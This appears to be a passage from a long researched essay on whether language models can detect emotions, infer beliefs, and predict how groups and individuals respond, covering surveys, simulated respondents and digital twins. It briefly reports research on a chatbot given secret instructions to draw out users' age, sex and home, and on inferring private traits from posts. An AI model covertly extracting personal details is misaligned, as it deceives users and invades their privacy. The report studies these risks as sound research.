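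Reichman and colleagues then compared these directions with those from eight datasets of human writing, including tweets, news headlines, Hindi short stories and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The listed datasets cover six languages (English, Spanish, German, Hindi, Italian and French), although the abstract gives the total as five. For each emotion, they measured the cosine similarity between its average direction in the human texts and in the rewritten sentences. A similarity of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. The average similarities were between 0.83 and 0.94, about as high in other languages as in English.

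However, probes using the same directions identified the emotion of individual human texts only 39% to 47% of the time. This is better than guessing, but far below what the paper's phrase "universal emotional subspace" might suggest. The two results are compatible because averaging over hundreds of angry texts cancels out their differences in topic and style, which are still present in any single text. A model can therefore represent anger consistently on average without clearly representing whether a particular tweet is angry.

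Reichman and colleagues also trained a small network to steer the hidden state towards a chosen emotion. Llama named that emotion for 9% of English texts before steering and 83% afterwards. In one case, the writer reported waiting in a long line without feeling impatient, but the steered rewrite described someone trying to contain their frustration. The directions can therefore control the model's answer. But the researchers trained the network to produce that answer, so its success is weaker evidence that the model normally relies on these directions.

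### The user's emotion and the assistant's

A chatbot has to distinguish the user's emotion from the one its reply should convey, because a panicked reply will not help a user who is panicking. Anthropic investigated whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 makes this distinction.

The researchers had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They averaged the hidden states for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions to get one direction per emotion. To check that these directions responded to more than emotional words, they changed only the dose in a message from a user who had taken Tylenol. The direction for "terrified" became more active when the dose went from safe to dangerous.

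They then compared activity at the end of the user's message with activity just before the reply, using messages to which the assistant should respond with a different emotion from the user's. The correlation between the two was only 0.11. Activity just before the reply correlated more strongly with the emotion of the reply (0.87) than activity at the end of the user's message did (0.59).

In another experiment, the researchers used two-person dialogues and varied each speaker's emotion separately. They found one set of directions for the emotion of whoever was speaking and another, almost unrelated set for the emotion of the other person. The first set represents the user's emotion when the user speaks and the assistant's when the assistant speaks. The same pattern appeared with characters called Person 1 and Person 2, so the model does not seem to have a separate set of directions for its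 own emotions. Anthropic stresses that none of this implies the model feels anything.

The directions mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words, and the researchers found no lasting record of how each speaker feels. The model can still look back at earlier parts of the conversation when that is relevant. For example, when a text described one person as calm and another as upset, then mentioned the calm one again, the "calm" direction became active again.

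The Tylenol message also shows how easily someone reading these directions could misjudge the user. The user says all the pain is gone and they feel great. "Terrified" is a sensible response to the dose, but it doesn't describe what the user feels. Someone monitoring the model would need to know whether an active direction represents the speaker's emotion or an assessment of the situation.

### What writers report about their own emotions

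The texts behind these results were produced to convey a specified emotion, like an actor's posed expressions. A language model wrote the stories in Anthropic's study and rewrote the sentences that Reichman and colleagues started with. Real writers, by contrast, are often ambiguous, ironic or guarded.

Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, describe a related confusion in research on faces, between how accurately observers judge a person's internal emotion and how they respond to the person's outward expression. Posed photographs are suitable for studying responses to expressions, but not for studying how accurately people judge emotions. The same distinction applies to text that readers have labelled.

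*Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (Tan, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports typical results for how often models agree with human observers. Three expert annotators marked each turn in nearly 2,000 dialogues as positive or negative. Language models matched them about 90% of the time in English and 75% in Chinese. The researchers then used a model of this kind to measure how well chatbots improve a user's mood over 40 turns of conversation. GPT-4o played the users, so the scores reflect how another model rated changes in GPT-4o's writing rather than changes in a person's mood.

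For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 social media users in the United States to submit their own recent posts and select every emotion each post expressed, from the 27 in GoEmotions plus "neutral". Six other people and five language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then labelled each of the 729 posts. Three of the six people matched the post's author in age group, gender and race, and the other three differed on at least two of these.

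The researchers combined the labels within each group by majority vote and compared them with the author's:

| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Readers similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Readers different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Precision is the share of a group's labels that the author had also chosen. Recall is the share of the author's labels that the group also chose. F1 combines the two and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. All three figures are averages over the emotions. The models' advantage came from recall, since they found more of the author's emotions than the readers did. When they named an emotion, they were right about as often as the readers.

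The readers who resembled the author did slightly better than the others. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference. A later section discusses whether models can infer such traits themselves.

Some of the disagreement had obvious causes. One author introduced a pet with "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove" and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. A stranger could hardly have guessed all three. Other posts came from Reddit discussions that the readers could not see. Many authors chose "neutral" for posts with clear emotional language.

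An F1 of 0.40 is low, but the test was strict. With 28 overlapping labels, a model that answers "joy" where the author chose "excitement" gets no credit. Li and colleagues also suspected that some authors had labelled carelessly. The fair upper limit is how well authors would match their own labels if they repeated the task a month later, which would surely be below 1. Comparing the models with human readers is more informative, because both faced the same difficulties. Even these older models did better than readers who were strangers to the author, though friends would have been harder to beat.

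The study also did not measure feelings directly. People reported what their own posts expressed, and someone can write a cheerful post while feeling miserable. A direct test would ask people how they feel as they write, without telling them that a model will predict their answers.

### What faces reveal

The longest dispute over whether outward signs reveal feelings concerns faces. The belief that faces reveal feelings influences legal judgments, policy and national security protocols, as Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) point out in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report* adds that organisations were already using or testing software based on this belief in hiring, surveillance and clinical diagnosis.

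Barrett objects that a scowl is an unreliable sign of anger. Two published figures for how often angry people scowl differ, but both are below half. The Times' *Scientists frown at technology’s ability to read facial expressions* (2019) quotes Barrett as saying that they scowl about 25% of the time on average. Pocket's *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions* gives about 35% for people in urban cultures, based on meta-analyses.

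How reliably a scowl indicates anger also depends on how often people scowl for other reasons. Suppose people are angry 10% of the time, scowl 30% of the time when angry, and scowl 5% of the time otherwise. Out of 1,000 moments, they would scowl in 30 while angry and in 45 while not angry, so 40% of scowls would occur when the person is angry. That is four times the overall rate of 10%, but software that labelled every scowl as anger would still be wrong 60% of the time.

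Even professional actors portray emotions inconsistently. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* (2021) analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. The actors portrayed only three of 13 kinds of emotion (fear, happiness and surprise) with even moderate reliability. Viewers also judged the photographs differently once they knew the scenarios.

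The evidence that faces reveal emotion comes mainly from averages across many people. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) reports on people in North America, Europe and Japan who watched 2,185 emotional videos. Across many viewers, facial responses to a video very accurately predicted the average feelings it produced. Individual expressions varied a great deal, partly because people felt different things. These results support using faces to find out which scene in a film frightens audiences, but give much less support to judging what one job applicant feels from their face.

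### Useful predictions without a true reading

One reply to all these objections is that a system may not need to know what anyone feels. For example, a company may want to predict whether a customer who is furious but writes politely will leave. It can train a model on past messages and cancellations. If some kinds of polite message tend to precede a cancellation, the model can learn this without identifying anger. The company can also check the predictions against what customers do, which it cannot do with a claim about their feelings.

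People also manage with imperfect readings of each other. The strangers in the study by Li and colleagues often missed the writer's emotions, yet strangers hold successful conversations online every day. A wrong guess does little harm if the other person can correct it, and a chatbot can ask people how they feel.

I find this reply convincing for uses that depend on behaviour, but it doesn't support claims about the feeling itself. An employer who rejects someone for seeming anxious, or a clinician who accepts a cheerful message as proof of recovery, is relying on the reading being true. Legal limits on emotion recognition, described in a later section, apply to some of these uses. The reply also holds only if the connection between words and behaviour stays the same. If customers learn that angry messages get refunds, more of them will write angrily, and the old predictions will become less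 accurate.

### Inferring what someone believes

Psychologists call the ability to work out what others know, want and believe "theory of mind". The standard test is the false-belief task. In one version, a bag is full of popcorn but its label says "chocolate". Sam, who has never looked inside, reads the label. The person taking the test is then asked what Sam believes is in the bag. The correct answer is chocolate, but young children often say popcorn because they know what is really there.

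Michal Kosinski gave eleven language models 40 false-belief tasks in *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024). Each task combined a false-belief story with three similar stories in which the character's belief was true, plus reversed versions of all four. A model had to answer all eight correctly to pass. The oldest models passed none of the tasks, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 passed 75%, about the same as six-year-old children in earlier studies. Luck cannot explain GPT-4's score, because a model choosing at random between two answers for each story would pass about one task in 256.

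The true-belief stories matter because of an objection Tomer Ullman had raised to an earlier version of the work, in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He made small changes to the stories that reversed the correct answer. In one, the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed the bag contained chocolate. It seemed to be repeating the usual answer to a puzzle that probably appeared many times in its training text. Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average score, since a system that kept track of what Sam can see should not make this mistake.

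In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), James Strachan and colleagues compared the models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 matched or exceeded people at understanding false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did worse at recognising a faux pas, where someone says something hurtful because they don't know a relevant fact. Follow-up questions suggested that GPT-4 could work out what the speaker knew but avoided committing to a conclusion. Llama 2, a weaker model, beat people on the same test, apparently because it tended to assume that speakers didn't know the relevant fact. A model's score may therefore not reflect how well it infers what people know.

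These models date from 2022 and 2023, so their errors are poor evidence about current systems. Even with better models, the tests would be limited because a story supplies all the relevant evidence in a few sentences, whereas in conversation someone has to find out what the other person knows. In the persuasion game described earlier, the newer model o3 did well against the bot when it could see what the bot knew and wanted, but badly when it had to ask, perhaps partly because of weak planning. A system that advises or persuades real people also has to choose what to ask and use the answers.

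There is also no agreed answer for what a real person believes, as there is for a character in a story. Li and colleagues cite Kenneth Joseph and others (2021), who compared the political positions that observers inferred from people's social media posts with those people's answers to opinion surveys. The two often differed. Some observers may have misread the posts, but people also post what they want their followers to see and may answer a confidential survey differently. A model trained only on the posts could not determine which of the two positions a person held.

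## Can models predict how groups of people will answer and react?

A model can get a group's total right while misjudging many of its members, as the earlier example of a new tax showed. The total is right only if the errors cancel out, but a single model that answers for everybody may make the same error every time.

### How simulated respondents work

Researchers usually predict a group's answers with simulated respondents. The procedure has four steps:

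1. Describe a person in the prompt, for example by age, sex, education, income and politics.

2. Give the model a survey question and record its answer.

3. Repeat this for hundreds or thousands of descriptions, in the same mix as the population.

4. Compare the distribution of the answers with that of a real survey.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, called this "silicon sampling" and tried it on GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. The third step corrects for the fact that people who write online are not a fair sample of the public. If *V* is a vote and *B* is a person's background, then

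P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backgrounds.

The model estimates P(V | B), the chance that someone with a given background votes a certain way. A representative survey provides P(B), the share of people with that background. If the model predicts that a candidate will win 80% of rural voters and 40% of urban ones, and a quarter of voters are rural, the forecast is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4, or 50%. Accurate population shares don't correct errors in the model's P(V | B), so the forecast still depends on how good those estimates are.

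In their first test, Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 play the participants in an earlier survey and list four words that describe Democrats or Republicans. One simulated strong Republican described Democrats as liberal, socialist, communist and atheist. The researchers then showed 7,675 lists, some by people and some by GPT-3, to 2,873 judges. The judges thought a human had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's.

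That result is weaker than it sounds, because a caricature of a Republican would probably pass the same test. Argyle and colleagues also reported that GPT-3's answers showed the same relationships between backgrounds, attitudes and votes as people's answers in national election surveys. They limited their claim to US politics, a subject with plenty of text on the web.

### When the average is right and the spread is wrong

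Suppose 100 people rate a proposed road charge from 0 to 10. Forty hate it and give it 1, twenty give it 5, and forty like it and give it 9, so the average is 5. A model simulating the same 100 people produces twenty-five 4s, fifty 5s and twenty-five 6s, which also average 5. But the standard deviation is 3.6 points for the real people and 0.7 for the simulated ones.

A mayor who saw only the simulated answers would wrongly expect indifference rather than conflict. The narrow spread would also mislead a researcher planning to test a leaflet that raises support by half a point. Based on the simulated spread, the researcher would calculate that about 30 people per group gives the usual 80% chance of detecting the effect, but with the real spread it would take about 800 per group.

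Adding more simulated respondents doesn't reduce any bias in the model's answers, even though ten thousand of them would shrink the calculated margin of error to almost nothing.

James Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT answer questions from the American National Election Studies, in which people rate political groups on a "feeling thermometer". According to Marciaga, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Public Health Responses using Survey-Augmented Large Language Models*, ChatGPT's answers were systematically biased and varied much less than those of matched human respondents. Bisbee and colleagues also found that small changes in the prompt's wording changed the distribution of answers.

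Models can also get a group's average answers wrong. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared models' answers to US opinion polls with those of different demographic groups. They found substantial mismatches, which persisted even when they prompted the models to represent a particular group.

One remedy for the narrow spread is to let the model answer in its own words. A second program then converts the text into a rating by comparing it with sample statements for each point on the scale. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes how PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive tested this method on 57 surveys about new personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses. The simulated answers had a realistic spread and reproduced people's ranking of the products about 90% as well as a repeat of the human surveys would have. However,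 the surveys measured whether people said they would buy a product, which is easier to predict than whether they actually buy it.

### Opinions

The best recent test of simulated opinions is *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). It used three models to predict answers that 500 members of a Dutch household panel gave in 2023. The panel answers surveys on many subjects every year. The study varied how much information the models were given about each person, from nothing to 34 background facts plus relevant answers from earlier surveys.

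The distance between the simulated and real distributions of answers was measured for each question, with 0 meaning that the two are identical. With GPT-5.4, the distance was 0.53 when the model was given no information about the respondents, 0.38 when it was given background facts, and 0.31 when it was also given their earlier answers. The share of individual answers that the model got exactly right rose much less, from 48% to 51% and then 53%, so most of the improvement was in matching the group. The next section covers how well such "digital twins" predict a named individual.

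The type of question mattered more than the choice of model. The simulations did best on family life, politics and religion, where answers are stable or follow from known facts, and worse on personality and leisure. They also did best on questions with few possible answers and little disagreement, where survey results are least likely to be surprising.

Jia and colleagues also grouped the real and simulated respondents separately by how similar their answers were, then checked whether the same people ended up together in both. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, almost every combination of model and method scored close to 0, and the best scored 0.13.

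Marciaga and colleagues found a similar weakness in simulated answers to American surveys about flu vaccination. The models generally reproduced how many people held each belief or reported each behaviour, but reproduced less accurately how these went together in the same person. For example, if half of a population trusts a vaccine and nearly all the same people get it, a simulation could get both totals right while spreading the vaccinated evenly among those who trust the vaccine and those who don't. A health agency would then conclude that trust is unrelated to vaccination. Marciaga and colleagues want to use simulated answers in models of epidemics, where such connections matter, but they advise against replacing human surveys with them.

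The researcher's choices can also change the result. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four of them: which model to use, how much randomness or reasoning to allow, how much demographic detail to give, and how to obtain an answer on a scale. With three options for each, there are 81 possible samples. A researcher who tries many and reports the one that looks most sensible will mostly confirm what they already believed. Preregistering the settings would prevent this, just as preregistering the analysis does in an ordinary experiment.

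For a familiar topic with a few possible answers, a simulated survey gives a reasonable first guess at the total for each answer. It is much less reliable for finding out who disagrees with whom or which opinions go together, and people often commission surveys to learn these things.

### Reactions to new messages

Researchers predict how people will react to a message by running a simulation with and without the message and taking the difference between the average answers. A simulation that predicts opinions well can still get this difference wrong. Suppose real support for a policy is 60% without a message and 62% with it. A model that predicts 61% both times is off by only one point on support, but it predicts that the message has no effect. If a model instead predicts 50% and 52%, it is off by 10 points on support but gets the message's effect exactly right.

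The best-known test of such predictions is a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants, and had GPT-4 simulate the participants' answers. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

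GPT-4 might have read about some of these experiments during training, so Hewitt and colleagues looked separately at studies that had not been published and so could not have been in the training data. There the correlation was 0.90, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for the main result. A smaller study, *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), also compared GPT-4 with human experts, using 119 experts and one large experiment. The correlation with the actual effects was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for the experts and only 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

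Predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still be the wrong size. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 4 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is a perfect 1. In a commentary on the version of the study published in *Nature* in July 2026, Steve Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, points out that GPT-4 predicted effects around twice as large as the real ones. *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a report in the German newspaper taz, says that human forecasters also overestimate. Someone who only wants to pick the best of several messages can ignore the overestimate, and a later section describes how persuaders use predictions in this way. But a researcher who plans an experiment around an effect twice its real size will recruit about a quarter of the people needed.

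Models also predict effects that human studies did not find. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by Cui and colleagues to repeat 156 published experiments with simulated participants. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. The narrow spread of simulated answers may be part of the reason, since it makes even a trivial difference between two groups look significant.

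#### What people say and what they do

Most of the 70 experiments measured what people said in a survey. According to the taz report, GPT-4's accuracy fell considerably on 15 large studies with field experiments, which observe people in ordinary life. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) also lists low correlations among the limits of the earlier results, both with field experiments and for differences in how demographic groups respond.

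*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects in social science experiments* (Li and Ji, 2026) used a climate experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries to investigate the difference between what people say and do. Participants saw one of 11 messages or none, then reported their beliefs and support for climate policies, and had a chance to act. Three small language models simulated each participant. Their predictions of individual scores were off by an average of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, almost the same as two simple statistical models fitted to real answers. But their predictions of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points, twice as much as the statistical models.

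The researchers then chose prompts as most users would have to, by comparing simulated answers with those of real people who had seen no message. Showing the models examples from similar respondents gave the best match, but it also made the predicted effects less accurate in eight of nine cases. For actions, Claude 3 Haiku's error rose from 8 points to 44.

Actions may have been so hard to predict because the simulated people acted on their beliefs far more consistently than real people do. The correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was only 0.11 among real participants, but between 0.39 and 0.75 among those simulated by GPT-4o-mini, depending on the prompt. When Li and Ji rewrote messages to argue the opposite case, predicted beliefs moved in the expected direction, but predicted actions showed no consistent pattern.

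Raw accuracy can hide such failures. *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes*, an article in the Brazilian magazine Revista Bula, reports a study in which 27 models predicted how 1,511 Serbian adults would react to 56 social media posts. The models were right 70.7% of the time, but always guessing the most common reaction would have been right 79.3% of the time. On the simpler question of whether a person would like or dislike a post, the best models did only modestly better than guessing, scoring about 65% on a measure that gives both answers equal weight, where guessing scores 50%.

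#### Forecasting the result directly

All these simulations used models that are now old or small. The strongest recent evidence comes from asking models to predict the results of experiments directly, rather than to simulate participants. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans that economists had registered before their experiments and asked for the size of each effect. To rule out memorisation, she used only results that became public after the models' training data ended, and allowed no web searches.

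The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers. Its typical (median) error was 0.053 standard deviations, about a third smaller than the 0.082 that would have come from always predicting the average effect in the other papers. That simple rule does fairly well because many effects in economics are close to zero. GPT-6 Astra's forecasts were also about the right size overall, whereas GPT-4 predicted effects twice as large as the real ones.

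The models were also fairly good at estimating their own uncertainty. Each gave ranges that were meant to contain the true result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time, and wider ranges tended to come with larger errors.

These forecasts covered a broad range of economic experiments, so they are a reason not to read too much into how GPT-4 and its contemporaries failed in the field. But it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from better models and how much from asking them for the effect directly. The 21 papers also came from researchers who had written unusually detailed plans, and Vivalt notes that such studies may be the easiest to forecast. She did not compare the models with human experts on the same questions.

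The evidence supports using models to rank messages before testing the best ones on people. It gives less support for relying on the predicted size of an effect, especially an effect on behaviour predicted with simulated respondents.

### Training models on behaviour itself

Another approach is to train the model on people's actual responses instead of relying on what it learned from the web. The most prominent example is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025. They built it by further training an existing language model on Psych-101, the collection of psychology experiments mentioned earlier.

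Hullman and colleagues describe three ways in which Centaur's developers tested it. In the first test, the model predicted the choices of new participants in experiments from its training data. In the second, it predicted choices in experiments that were not in that data. In both, it could base each prediction on the participant's real earlier choices. In the third, it had to continue from its own earlier choices, as it would in a real simulation. This is harder, because a small early error can distort the rest of the simulated session.

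Binz and colleagues concluded that Centaur can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language", which is a very broad claim to base on a sample of experiments. Oh and Gobet's later work gives some reason for caution, because most of the small models they trained on the same collection gained no such advantage on unfamiliar kinds of experiment.

A different criticism is that Centaur predicts choices without explaining them. Suppose people turn down a bet with equal chances of winning and losing £10. A psychologist might explain that losses weigh about twice as heavily as gains, which implies that people will accept the bet once the prize rises above about £20. Anyone can test that rule and find where it fails. Centaur would give only the probability that people refuse, calculated from billions of numbers that nobody can read as a theory. That may be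 enough for someone who just wants a forecast, but without an explanation it is hard to know when the forecasts will stop working.

Binz and colleagues partly address this by having a language model describe the strategy that people seemed to follow in an experiment. They turned the description into a simpler, conventional psychological model and tested how well that model predicted people's choices. The language model suggests an explanation, and the simpler model's success in predicting choices is the evidence for it.

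Other researchers have trained models on surveys. In 2025, Joseph Suh and colleagues, and separately Yong Cao and colleagues, trained models to reproduce the whole distribution of answers to a question. A common way to do this is to penalise the model by

Σ p × log₂(p / q),

where *p* is the share of people who gave an answer, *q* is the share the model predicted, and the sum runs over all the answers. Suppose 60% of people favour a policy, 30% oppose it and 10% are unsure. A model that predicts 95%, 4% and 1% has the right winner but receives a penalty of 0.81 bits. One that predicts 50%, 35% and 15% receives only 0.03 bits. The training therefore acts directly against the narrow spread that affects ordinary simulated respondents.

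Kolluri and colleagues trained models on survey experiments instead. But all these methods need human data to learn from, so they are least useful where nobody has asked the questions before.

### Groups scarce in the training data

Some researchers hope that simulated respondents will make it easier to study people whom surveys rarely reach, such as small minorities or elites. But a model's training data probably contains the least text about these people. The earlier objection by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson applies most strongly here, because outsiders may have written much of the text about a small group.

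*Answering the persona* reports a test of how well a model reproduced differences between countries in the European Social Survey, which asks the same questions across the continent. When the prompts did not name the respondents' country, the typical correlation between simulated and real national averages was −0.03, so the model could not predict which countries would score high or low. Naming the country raised the correlation to 0.52, which still leaves about three-quarters of the variation between countries unexplained, and the result varied a lot from question to question.

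The difficulty remains with newer models. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested two ways of simulating a little-studied national population with GPT-5.4. The faster method did at least as well as the slower one, but both gave answers that differed meaningfully from real people's.

Predictions of reactions have the same weakness. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments from well-known economics publications, with lower accuracy on studies of ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. A review of this work in *Simulating Public Opinion* also mentions worse results for studies about gender or conducted outside the West. The 276 experiments were already published, so a model's training data may have included reports of some of them, and the 78% could overstate its accuracy.

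A shortage of text cannot explain every difference in accuracy between groups. Bickley notes that GPT-4's predictions in the *Nature* study were somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples, but there is plenty of text by or about Democrats. In the Dutch panel, accuracy hardly differed by sex, age or type of household, but it was much lower for people whose answers were unusual. A model may therefore predict a demographic group's answers well on average but those of its least typical members poorly, and checking accuracy by age and sex would not reveal this.

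### When a simulation counts as evidence

Researchers who use simulated answers usually show that these match human answers on some questions, then rely on them for others. Hullman and colleagues argue that this can be good enough for exploration, such as spotting a confusing question or choosing which of several experiments to run. But this approach cannot guarantee that the answers to the new questions are unbiased, and the climate experiment shows how badly it can go wrong.

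They recommend a different approach, called statistical calibration, for studies that are meant to confirm a hypothesis. The researcher surveys some real people, simulates those same people and many others, and uses the real answers to correct the simulated ones. In its simplest form,

estimate = average of all simulated answers + average of (real answer − simulated answer) among the people surveyed.

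Suppose 10,000 simulated respondents rate a policy at 60 out of 100 on average. A researcher surveys 200 randomly chosen people, who rate it at 52 on average. Their simulated counterparts rate it at 58. The simulation is 6 points too high for these people, so the researcher subtracts 6 from 60 to get a corrected estimate of 54.

The correction removes the bias, but how much precision the simulation adds depends on how well it predicts individuals' answers. Suppose the real answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. If the differences between real and simulated answers have a standard deviation of 20, the combined estimate is about as precise as a survey of 310 people, 110 more than were interviewed. If that standard deviation is 25, the simulation adds no precision. Hullman and colleagues warn that the gains may be modest because human behaviour is so variable.

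Calibration also works only if the people surveyed represent the population of interest and answer the same question. It is therefore least useful for the groups that are hardest to reach, because researchers must still survey some of their members.

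## Can models predict one particular person?

A model has information about an individual only if it predicts that person better than their age, sex and politics alone would. Many well-known accuracy figures come without this comparison, and some look much less impressive once researchers make it.

### Traits inferred from digital records

Some of the best-known early research used Facebook likes. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel studied more than 58,000 volunteers. They put the volunteers' likes in a table with a row for each user, a column for each of some 55,000 things people could like, and a 1 wherever a user had liked something. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes how they used singular value decomposition to reduce the columns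 to 100 components, each combining likes that tend to occur together. They then predicted each user's traits from these components.

Given one Democrat and one Republican, the model correctly identified which was which 85% of the time. Given one gay man and one straight man, it was right 88% of the time. This is much easier than finding the gay men in a whole population. Suppose 50 men in 1,000 are gay. A model this good could flag 40 of them, but it would also flag about 190 of the other 950, so 83% of the men it flagged would be straight.

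In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell compared predictions from likes with friends' judgements. According to *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being*, which reuses their predictions, they fitted a type of regression that drops likes with little predictive value. They trained it on nine-tenths of the users at a time and tested it on the rest. The model's estimates correlated at 0.56 with users' own questionnaire scores, compared with 0.49 for friends' ratings. However, accuracy was measured against how users described themselves, so a friend who noticed something the user wouldn't admit would have counted as wrong.

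Other studies have found weaker relationships. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis by Azucar and others, in which the correlations ranged from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation that a prediction explains, so even 0.40 leaves 84% of the variation in extraversion unexplained.

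Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) compared Facebook data with demographics in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*. Among 2,623 Americans, likes and status updates alone predicted income with a correlation of up to 0.43. Adding them to socio-demographic facts explained a further 6% to 16% of the variation in income. People's online records therefore contain a modest amount of information that group membership doesn't supply.

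### Private facts in ordinary posts

The Facebook studies needed thousands of users whose traits the researchers already knew. A language model can infer one person's traits from their posts without special training. In an example from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), a commuter complains about being stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual kind of turn.

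Staab and colleagues had nine models infer up to eight attributes of the people behind 520 Reddit profiles. GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% of its first guesses correct. It was right 98% of the time about sex, 86% about location and 63% about income. The researchers estimate that a model does this work 240 times as fast as human labellers, at a hundredth of the cost.

The 85.5% measures GPT-4's agreement with the researchers, who had labelled the profiles by reading the posts. They chose forums likely to contain personal information and scored GPT-4 only on labels they were at least "quite certain" about. GPT-4 would probably do worse on users who reveal less.

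When Staab and colleagues used commercial software to remove every place, name, date and number it detected, GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell only from about 86% to 55%. The software helped most when writers had stated a fact outright, but it often left in clues such as local slang or habits. The researchers also simulated a friendly chatbot with secret instructions to find out the user's age, sex and home. It got 59% of these details right, but GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, so real people might have given away more or less.

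### A chatbot's picture of its user

A chatbot may make such inferences in an ordinary conversation without being told to. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states of a chatbot from Meta's Llama 2 family. The probes could read the chatbot's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The team built a dashboard that showed these estimates beside the conversation and updated them as it went on.

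Users could also change an estimate, and the system would steer the model's hidden state to match. This changed the chatbot's answers, so the model seems to use the information. People who tried the dashboard liked seeing the estimates and said they felt more in control. The dashboard also helped them expose biased answers.

All four attributes describe groups, though, so a chatbot that adapts to these estimates is adapting to a type of person.

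GPT-4 and Llama 2 both date from 2023. More recent research has focused on the harder task of predicting how one particular person will answer new questions.

### Twins built from long interviews

The best-known digital twins come from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It asked about their lives and their views on current issues, and improvised follow-up questions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American life and opinion, filled in a personality questionnaire, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

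To create a twin, the researchers put the transcript of a person's interview into a model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person. They removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, because the transcript might have contained the answers.

People don't always repeat their own answers, so a perfect match is too much to expect. The researchers therefore used normalised accuracy:

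normalised accuracy = share of the person's answers that the twin matches ÷ share of those answers that the person repeats later.

Suppose Maria answers 100 questions and gives the same answer to 80 of them two weeks later. If her twin matches 68 of her original answers, its normalised accuracy is 68/80, or 0.85.

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports results from a later version of the study. On the General Social Survey, normalised accuracy was 0.83 for twins built from interviews, 0.86 when the prompt also included survey answers, and 0.74 with demographics alone. On the economic games, the figure was 0.66. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), the first version reported a larger advantage for interviews, about 0.85 compared with 0.70 for demographics.

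A score of 0.74 makes demographics seem very informative, but a model could reach it without knowing anything about anyone. In the latest version of the study, always choosing the sample's most common answer matched 59.3% of people's answers, and people repeated 79.5% of their own. Dividing one by the other gives about 0.75. The raw figures from that version, which used Claude Opus 5.5, are therefore easier to interpret:

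| Source of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Average error in economic games (0 to 1 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer (survey) or average choice (games) | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

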